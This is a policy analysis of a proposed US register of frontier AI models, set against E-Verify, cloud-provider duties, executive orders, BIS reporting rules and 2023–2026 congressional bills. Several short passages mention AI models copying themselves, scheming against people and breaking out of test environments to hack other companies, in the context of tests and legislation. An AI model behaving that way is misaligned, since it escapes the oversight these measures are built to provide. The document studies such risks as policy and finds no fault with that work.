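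The evidence on E-Verify is much better. The research company Westat evaluated the system for the government, using cases from April to June 2008. Dark Reading reported that about 6.2% of the queries concerned unauthorised workers, and that the system wrongly cleared 54% of them. It was still right in 96% of cases overall, according to Security Magazine, because most workers are authorised.

About 62 of every 1,000 E-Verify cases involved unauthorised workers. The system cleared 33 of these workers and caught 29. It also wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 938. It made 40 errors in 1,000 cases, so it was 96% accurate even though it missed more than half of the unauthorised workers. A registry could report similarly high accuracy if nearly all developers registered, even if buyers' checks missed most of the few that didn't.

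A later evaluation on the E-Verify website found that the share of authorised workers whom the system wrongly flagged at first had fallen from 0.7% to 0.3%. Jenks told a House committee in 2025 that E-Verify had confirmed 97.8% of cases almost instantly. Neither figure measures how many unauthorised workers the system now misses.

Most of the workers the system missed in 2008 had used the details of a real person who was allowed to work. Photographs were supposed to stop this, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that the system still relied on employers to compare them by eye. In the 2019 fiscal year, the system cleared about 280,000 non-citizens without a photo comparison. The office also found that the agency had no way to monitor whether employers were comparing photos as required.

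A dishonest AI company could sell an unregistered model under the identifier of a registered one. The buyer would find a genuine entry in the registry and have no way to tell that a different model was answering its requests. Hashes and fingerprints could link the entry to the actual model, but only if someone with access to the weights made the comparison.

Governments have also rarely punished employers for hiring unauthorised workers. Arizona has required all employers to use E-Verify since 2008, but by 2025 it had fined only three companies for employing unauthorised workers, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Across the country, prosecutors charged fewer than 15 employers in most years after 1986. Only 14% of US employers had joined E-Verify by June 2025. If AI buyers expected as little enforcement, many would skip the check.

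Employers who use E-Verify can still get into trouble. It cleared a police officer in Maine who lacked valid work authorisation, and the Department of Homeland Security then called the police department "reckless" for relying on it. A registry law should protect buyers who checked the registry and got a wrong answer.

A model registry would have some advantages over E-Verify. It would contain perhaps a few dozen models, whereas E-Verify processed more than 39 million cases in 2019. The leading developers are well known and want large corporate clients, whose lawyers would insist on warranties. Buyer checks would probably work well on those developers but much less well on obscure sellers whose customers don't care about the law.

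### Government purchasing

The federal government could refuse to buy unregistered models or to hire contractors that use them. E-Verify is a precedent here too. The system is voluntary for most employers, but a presidential order and a later procurement rule required many federal contractors to use it. A president could probably do something similar for AI models while Congress was still debating a wider law, if an agency had already set up a register.

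A registration requirement in federal contracts would be easy to enforce, because the government could stop paying a supplier that broke it. Losing federal business might matter more to a large developer than a fine would. The requirement would have little effect on a company that sells only to consumers, or on a foreign developer with no prospect of a federal contract.

### Cloud providers

Many AI companies rent computers from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these providers keep records for regulators, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines similarly check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding.

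Providers already have much of the information they would need, because they bill customers by the number of machines and the time used. From this they can calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training. Reaching 10^26 operations took tens of thousands of the best chips of 2024 running for about three months, so few customers would need a closer look. Software can also help identify what kind of work a machine is doing. In one experiment it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, though Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a false report to a regulator.

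A cloud provider can easily close an account, but it can't currently tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. This is a serious problem for enforcement, because a registry would need providers to block particular models. Customers that serve a model on a large scale could be asked to declare its identifier, which the provider could look up in the registry, but a customer could lie and give the identifier of a different registered model.

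A developer could also spread its work over several providers so that none saw the total. The providers would notice only if they shared information. Heim and colleagues also worry about providers that own an AI company or partner closely with one. Google runs its own data centres, OpenAI has had close ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic has had close ties to Amazon. Both partners profit from fast progress and might agree to report false figures.

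In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The proposal did not cover American customers. Providers would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used in cyber-attacks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The National Law Review reported that Commerce would have gained the power to prohibit or restrict access to American cloud services.

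BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, accepted public comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. The proposal relied partly on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

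Commerce took a different approach to remote computing in November 2026, when BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the chips in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are, but it doesn't require them to ask which models those customers run.

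### Access to the courts

Hadfield notes that a company's capacity to sue and be sued depends on its registration. Many US states, for example, bar out-of-state companies from suing in their courts until they register. Congress could treat AI developers the same way, so that a developer with an unregistered model couldn't sue a customer for an unpaid bill.

This would cost the government almost nothing, because customers sued by an unregistered developer would raise the lack of registration themselves. California applies a harsher version to unlicensed building contractors, who can't sue for payment and whose clients can demand back money already paid.

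The threat is weaker when customers pay in advance. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot by credit card rarely owes the developer enough to be worth suing over. The rule could also let a buyer knowingly use an unregistered model and then refuse to pay. To prevent this, the law could fine the buyer as well.

### A bank downloads a foreign model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model above the threshold but doesn't register it in the United States. An American bank downloads the weights for free and runs the model on its own servers to summarise loan applications. The table compares this with a bank that pays an American hosting company for access to the same model.

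| Lever | Bank runs the model itself | Bank pays a US host |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to check registration | Applies only if the law covers use as well as purchase | Applies |
| Fine on the user | Possible if the duty applies | Possible |
| Fine on the developer | Hard to collect abroad | Hard to collect, but officials could fine the host |
| De-registration (if the model had been registered) | Makes use illegal, but the copy still runs | The host can cut off access |
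| Government purchasing | Matters only if the bank has federal contracts | Matters if the bank or host has federal contracts |
| Duties on cloud providers | No effect | Applies if the host rents its computers |
| Bar on suing | No effect, since the bank owes nothing | The host can't sue for unpaid bills |

Whether the bank with its own servers must check a model's registration depends almost entirely on how Congress words the duty to check. The 2023 proposal would ban the use of an unregistered model's "services", but it is unclear whether a free download is a service. The 2024 version covers the bank because it applies to anyone using a model in a business. In 2026 Hadfield wrote that the answer depends on the risks of such models.

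Even under the broadest wording, regulators would have to detect the illegal use. This is difficult when a user runs a free copy of a model on its own computers, because there is no seller, payment or call to an outside API to trace. A bank is one of the easier users to police, because government examiners already inspect it and its managers don't want to explain an illegal model to them. A small design studio running the same model would probably never be caught.

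De-registration is weakest for downloaded models, because it can't disable a copy that a business such as a bank already has. The law could require businesses to check once a month whether their downloaded models are still registered. This would stop most banks from using a de-registered model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group.

Hadfield argues that making registration a condition of access to the American market would help to regulate foreign developers. This argument is persuasive for companies that sell subscriptions to Americans. But a company that gives its model's weights away may earn nothing from American users and have no reason to register. A bank that used the model would then bear the penalty, losing a useful tool because of a form it can't complete itself.

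Congress could let the bank or a hosting company register the model instead, as the EU's chemicals law does with importers. Either could count the model's parameters to report its size, and could run tests. But they would know little about the training data beyond what the developer had published, so the registry entry would be incomplete.

The government could require websites that distribute model weights to check for registration before offering a download, much as China's regulators remove AI services that haven't been filed with them. Most businesses get their models from a few large sites, so this would reach far more users than inspections could. Anyone determined to get an unregistered model could still download it from a site abroad or copy it from someone who already has it.

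## Has the US government already required such reports?

The US government has required such reports at least once. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent AI developers a mandatory survey, and it later proposed to collect such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and his administration's arrangements since then have been voluntary.

### Executive Order 14110

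President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to make companies report if they were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

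The Commerce Department restated the reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). Developers had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sabotage and hacking
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

The order's compute thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster to report its total computing power and location, which the 2024 registry design leaves out.

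### The Defense Production Act

A president can't create a new duty for private companies just by signing an order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government make sure American industry can supply the military. The Act lets the president demand reports and inspect records where necessary to administer it, and specifically allows studies of whether industry can support national defence. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had already used this power to survey other industries about their staff, supply chains and research.

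BIS gave several reasons why AI models fell within the Act. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies could supply more advanced models. It also needed to know whether those models were reliable enough for military use and safe from hackers. Finally, it had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

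The argument is strongest for questions about who is building large models and how well the builders protect them. It is weaker for some of the test results BIS wanted, such as whether a model could copy itself. BIS connected these results to defence by arguing that officials might need to invest in countermeasures. The Act's wording is broad enough that a court might have accepted this, but no court had ruled on it before the revocation.

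Even on a generous reading, the Act would support only part of a registry. It lets officials collect information, but it doesn't ban the sale of a model whose developer failed to report, or require customers to check that the developer has reported. It also generally bars officials from publishing what companies submit in confidence, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

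### The January 2024 survey

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. The Federal Register notice confirms that BIS collected information this way, so at least some companies filed reports. The notice doesn't name them or give their number, and outsiders can't judge how complete or useful the answers were.

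The survey supports Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 claim that the government could begin collecting information before Congress passed a new law. BIS did so within three months, using its existing staff and powers, but it had to find the developers itself. A registry would require companies to come forward before they could legally sell their models.

### The proposed quarterly reports

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed turning the one-off survey into a regular duty, which *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called a "mandatory reporting requirement". The rule would have covered any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines. At 40% of that speed, a cluster would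 need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

Suppose the rule had taken effect and the developer of the hypothetical model B planned to start training on 1 August. By 15 April, it would have to email BIS about every activity above the thresholds that it planned before 15 October, including this training run. BIS would reply with detailed questions. If it sent them on 1 May, the developer would have to answer by 31 May, two months before training began. The developer would then have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

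After that, the developer would report every quarter. If it had nothing new above the thresholds, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

Officials would have learned about B much earlier than under the registry designs, which require registration only at release. They would also have learned about large models that companies never released. But the first answers would mostly have described plans, with test results coming later. The quarterly reports would have excluded models trained mainly on biological data, like the invented model C, because BIS intended to cover them in a separate survey.

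The rule applied only to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to people located in the United States. A Chinese company with no American presence could have sold Americans access to its model without reporting anything, whereas a registry would make reporting a condition of entering the American market.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, and 1,000 hours each for five. Either amount is very little work for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

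BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the safe storage of the data and the thresholds. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. BIS's own figures partly support the objection. The bureau acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, and its low estimate allowed for nobody having to report. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26, which strengthens the objection. However, BIS planned to update the thresholds as the technology changed, and it could have done so without waiting for Congress.

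### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with many of his predecessor's other actions (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS had not finalized its proposed rule by then, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report.

A final rule would have been harder to remove. An agency repealing one must normally publish its reasons and invite comments, which takes months, although it can stop enforcing the rule in the meantime. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order a similar survey.

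### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

The government has also relied on voluntary agreements that let NIST test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and left out other frontier developers. The testing centre's independence is also in doubt, since its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

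On 2 June 2026, Trump created a wider voluntary scheme through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design it. It works as follows:

1. Officials use classified tests to measure how well a model can carry out or defend against cyber-attacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
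3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier outline would have allowed the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

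Officials can learn more from 30 days with a model than from a registry entry, because they can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. They also don't need to use compute as a rough measure of capability. But the order concerns only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the NSA could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Congress also hadn't provided new money for the work. The government would also collect sensitive model details in federal systems, which creates the same risk of theft as a confidential registry.

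Outsiders know little about how the scheme works in practice. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The September accord and the SI Force

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House did not announce a way to enforce these promises, and Trump called them "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

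Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and allied advocacy groups had already argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, so a registry alone wouldn't have satisfied them.

Trump then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. The name follows an order, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that he had signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, which would take it to about 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control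 of models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

In early December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the September promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists SpaceX in place of xAI and gives these deadlines:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give a group of its own staff the job of tracking how safe its models are |
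| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the audits have no deadline. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no auditor had examined any of its models by then.

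### Is approval before release compulsory?

Hashim and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They offered no evidence for this, and the published documents suggest otherwise. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The September promises and the SI Force's deadlines are also voluntary.

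The description is more plausible if it refers to the pressure on companies. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5. Export controls are legally binding, and they let officials act against a particular model without a general approval system. Developers therefore have a strong reason to offer their next models for review and to wait if officials object. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes the order as formally voluntary but notes how extensive a process it creates for reviewing models before release.

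So a company that releases a model without asking breaks no published federal rule on AI approval, but it takes a risk. Breaking the September promises might also carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noted that he left out the commission.

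### How close did any of this come to a registry?

| Measure | Official entry for each model? | Disclosure compulsory? | Can buyers check? | Survives a new president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 survey | No, only confidential answers | Yes | No | No, Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Proposed quarterly reports | No, only confidential reports | Yes, if finalised | No | Never took effect |
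| NIST testing agreements | No | No | No | Only if both sides want to continue |
| Executive Order 14409 | No public entry, but the NSA can designate a model | No | No | A successor could revoke it |
| September accord and SI Force | No | No | No | Depends on the president and the companies |
| 2024 registry design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Congress repealed it |

The proposed quarterly reports came closest to the academic proposals in content because they would have covered training, security and test results. BIS could have built a private list of models from them. The 2026 measures give officials better access to some models, but only with the developer's consent. A hospital or bank still has no federal list where it can look up a model before buying it.

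A president who wanted a registry could restart the survey under the Defense Production Act and require federal contractors to use only models whose developers had answered it. That would make disclosure compulsory and create a check for one large group of buyers. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the check to private buyers and to stop the next president from cancelling the scheme.

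## How far has Congress taken up the idea?

Members of Congress have proposed registration several times since 2023, usually as part of a larger scheme, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, comes closest to a registry, but it would list large developers, not their models. Most of the other proposals go straight to testing models or requiring permission to release them.

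Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors who want to continue will have to introduce them again.

### Licensing plans of 2023 and 2024

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023, two months after the Carnegie commentary. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body would have kept a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and the harms they had caused.

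The senators described a licence, although they used the word "register". To keep it, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report incidents, conditions that the Carnegie plan did not set.

In April 2024 four senators led by Mitt Romney, a Republican, proposed a similar system for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to tell the government before training such a model and obtain a licence before releasing it. Officials would have considered only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Licences would have been tiered, so a developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but sell a riskier one only to vetted customers.

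The group introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress that December. It would have created a safety review office to oversee advanced chips and rented computing power as well as frontier models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Both plans would have given officials much of the information a registry collects. But officials would have had to use it to decide whether a model could go on sale, and in 2024 McKernon and colleagues thought safety tests were too weak to support such decisions.

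### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

The stated purpose of Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation. Hadfield's argument for registration is similar.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before selling them, Biometric Update reported. The bill does not set a passing score. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme, and developers that broke the law would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter.

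Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, officials would look for signs that a model could help make weapons, copy itself, scheme against people or automate AI research. They would then send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. MIRI's supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, points out that officials could even consider nationalisation. The bill therefore prepares for heavier regulation, which McKernon and colleagues denied was a purpose of their registry.

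The department would need a list of the models covered by the programme to run it. The list would help the testers, but it would be of little use to a hospital choosing a model, because the bill doesn't require customers to check anything.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later the two sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

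### The FRONTIER Act

Support for licensing had faded. OpenAI called for licences in 2023, but lawmakers later moved towards requiring developers to publish their own safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act followed this approach. It relied on private audits and gave no agency the power to block releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

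Obernolte and Trahan introduced the reworked bill in July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The House numbered it H.R. 9925 and sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect and "only the first step" in a statement from Obernolte's office.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. It counts their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

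| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
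| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Only developers in the upper two tiers would register, and a developer has to meet both financial tests to reach those tiers. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would therefore stay off the register, however capable its models were. The bill would not cover the start-up behind the hypothetical model C at all, because that biology model used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

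A new Under Secretary of Commerce would run the scheme and review the thresholds at least every two years, but could raise them and not lower them.

#### What a developer would file

The bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives calls the filing a "disclosure statement". It would contain:

- every name under which the developer does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in the United States
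- its major owners
- three contact people, the first of whom answers inquiries under the Act

The ownership rules are stricter for private companies, which would name everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the previous five years. A company listed on a stock exchange would name only an owner with at least 50%, if it had one.

The list of required facts includes nothing about models. Suppose a developer large enough to register files one statement, trains model B, and later releases B2 and B3. The developer doesn't have to add any of these models to its entry, so a buyer couldn't look them up there.

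Developers would have to renew the statement every year, or earlier if they transferred ownership of a frontier model or the facts changed materially. The 2024 registry design includes twice-yearly updates, but company addresses and owners change less often than a model's abilities. Fees would cover the cost of running the register.

The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed, without their contact details. The bill does not make clear whether the list would include owners.

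The bill is broader than the scholars' proposal in one respect. A large developer without a current statement could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. The requirement would therefore apply during training and to models used only within the company, whereas McKernon and colleagues would not require registration until release. But officials would learn only that the company existed and who owned it. They would probably already know this about a firm that had spent $1 billion on AI.

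#### Where the facts about models would go

Other parts of the bill would provide more useful information. Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new or substantially modified model, giving the release date, intended uses, restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Some of this would be in machine-readable form, so that outsiders could check claims about models more easily.

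A developer could black out trade secrets or details that threatened security, but would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

An official could build a private catalogue of released models from these reports. It would contain more about risk than some registry entries, since the bill requires large developers to explain how they assess risk. But the reports need not state a model's compute, number of parameters or amount of training data, figures that McKernon and colleagues wanted for forecasting new abilities.

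Only staff with a specific need could read the confidential reports, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports of incidents and catastrophic risks. This resembles the sealed part of the 2024 registry, except that the facts about each model would be spread across separate reports instead of kept in one entry.

#### Penalties and emergency orders

A large developer that failed to register, filed false information or didn't pay the fee on time would owe a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer at the bottom of the large tier spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so the fine would add roughly 1% to its costs.

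The bill sets a much higher maximum, $1 million per violation per day, for breaches of the section that includes the registration duty. Government lawyers might argue that this maximum also applies to unregistered developers, but courts usually apply the more specific rule. An injunction may be the stronger threat. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the section, and the court could order an unregistered developer to stop work on its models until it registered.

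Customers would face no penalty, so the FRONTIER Act lacks the buyer checks on which the scholars' registry relies.

The bill would let the government halt a model without touching its developer's registration. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk" in these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and, unless the danger is too urgent, gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.
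2. A provisional order can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several kinds of incident.

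These provisions settle questions that Hadfield's de-registration proposal leaves open, such as what danger justifies a suspension and how long it can last. They would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials again used export controls against a model, as they did with Fable 5, they would have to show that they had a different reason.

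An order would not disable downloaded copies of a model. The bill puts no duty on customers, so a bank could lawfully keep using its copy.

#### The revised version

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though the two are still talking.

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. The clearest change in the revised bill is that it would leave stronger state laws in force, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Large developers could then face a federal register and one or more state registers. The revised bill also has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills of December.

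### From disclosure back to permission

By September 2026, negotiators were working on a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Ten days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on a lighter measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain companies.

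The two bills that followed go further than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

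Hashim and colleagues describe no separate register in either bill. The MONITOR Act would require permission for models without registering them first, though a list of approved models would partly serve as a register, since any model not on it would be off the market. The SAFE AI Act would also omit registration and go straight to testing models, with a power to refuse them.

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would restrict developers more than the scholars' registry would. Under the registry, a developer could file its form and release a large model the same day, even if its own tests had found a danger, though officials might later suspend the registration. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test the model before the company's own staff could use it.

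That last step would close the largest gap in the 2024 registry design, which leaves out models that never reach the public. The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight at specified levels. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials could learn from a registry entry that such research was under way, but the registry would not give them the power to slow it.

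Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Jacobs justified the bill by pointing out that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her reasoning assumes that the government already knows enough to set standards, whereas Hadfield argues for registering models first because it does not.

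Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. A register could operate in the meantime, because officials can accept forms before they have agreed on tests. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would still give large developers a year to register.

Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three December bills. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act in November, so its text may change before the sponsors introduce it.

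### Narrower registers and reporting bills

The proposal most like a register of models comes from copyright policy. In February 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act. Schiff's office summarises the bill in *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (2026). Before releasing a new generative model, a company would send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, a notice summarising all the copyrighted works in the training data. The office would publish the notices in an online database, and companies that failed to file would face civil penalties.

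The CLEAR Act would require a notice for each model before release, but no safety test. It would also apply to models already on sale, which the 2024 registry design deliberately leaves out. But its sponsors want to help authors, musicians and other creators get paid. The notice would not cover a model's compute or dangerous abilities, and the Act would make public the information that McKernon and colleagues advised against requesting at first.

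A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a register of foreign AI developers. That register, like the one scholars propose, would have little power over a foreign company that gives its model away. Large frontier developers would instead write plans to manage catastrophic risk, publish facts about their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office.

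Two other House bills seek information without creating a registry. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would set disclosure requirements for how companies build, train and deploy models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). Its sponsors complain that the public can't find out what data went into the models or how developers tested them, which a confidential registry would not change.

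The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is aimed at models inside AI laboratories. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, CAISI could ask developers for internal figures on how much AI research their systems do, including work that no human reviews. This authority would be tied to testing agreements between the government and companies, so a developer without an agreement might not have to answer, whereas a registry would cover it by law.

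### Did the scholars influence Congress?

The sponsors did not credit Hadfield, the Carnegie commentary or the 2024 report when they announced the SAFE AI, CLEAR and Self-Improving AI Monitoring Acts, so the announcements are not direct evidence that the scholars influenced the bills. The similarities between the bills and the scholars' design have other plausible explanations.

Blumenthal and Hawley had heard the case for licensing before the commentary appeared, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended licences for powerful models at a May 2023 hearing of the subcommittee they led. The FRONTIER Act's register probably owes more to state law. In their summary, its sponsors describe the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as closely related to the bill, and New York's law also has a register of large developers.

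The private verifiers in the July bill resemble the licensed firms in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. The bill sets the goal that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each applicant for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are good enough. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had checked failed to meet the goal, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

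In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the advocacy group Fathom, praised the bill for creating a "competitive market of independent verifiers". That is close to Hadfield's reasoning, but it doesn't show how the idea reached the bill's drafters. If Hadfield influenced the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers are more likely to reflect that influence than the register, which omits the models that the scholars wanted governments to see.

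### The proposals against the scholarly design

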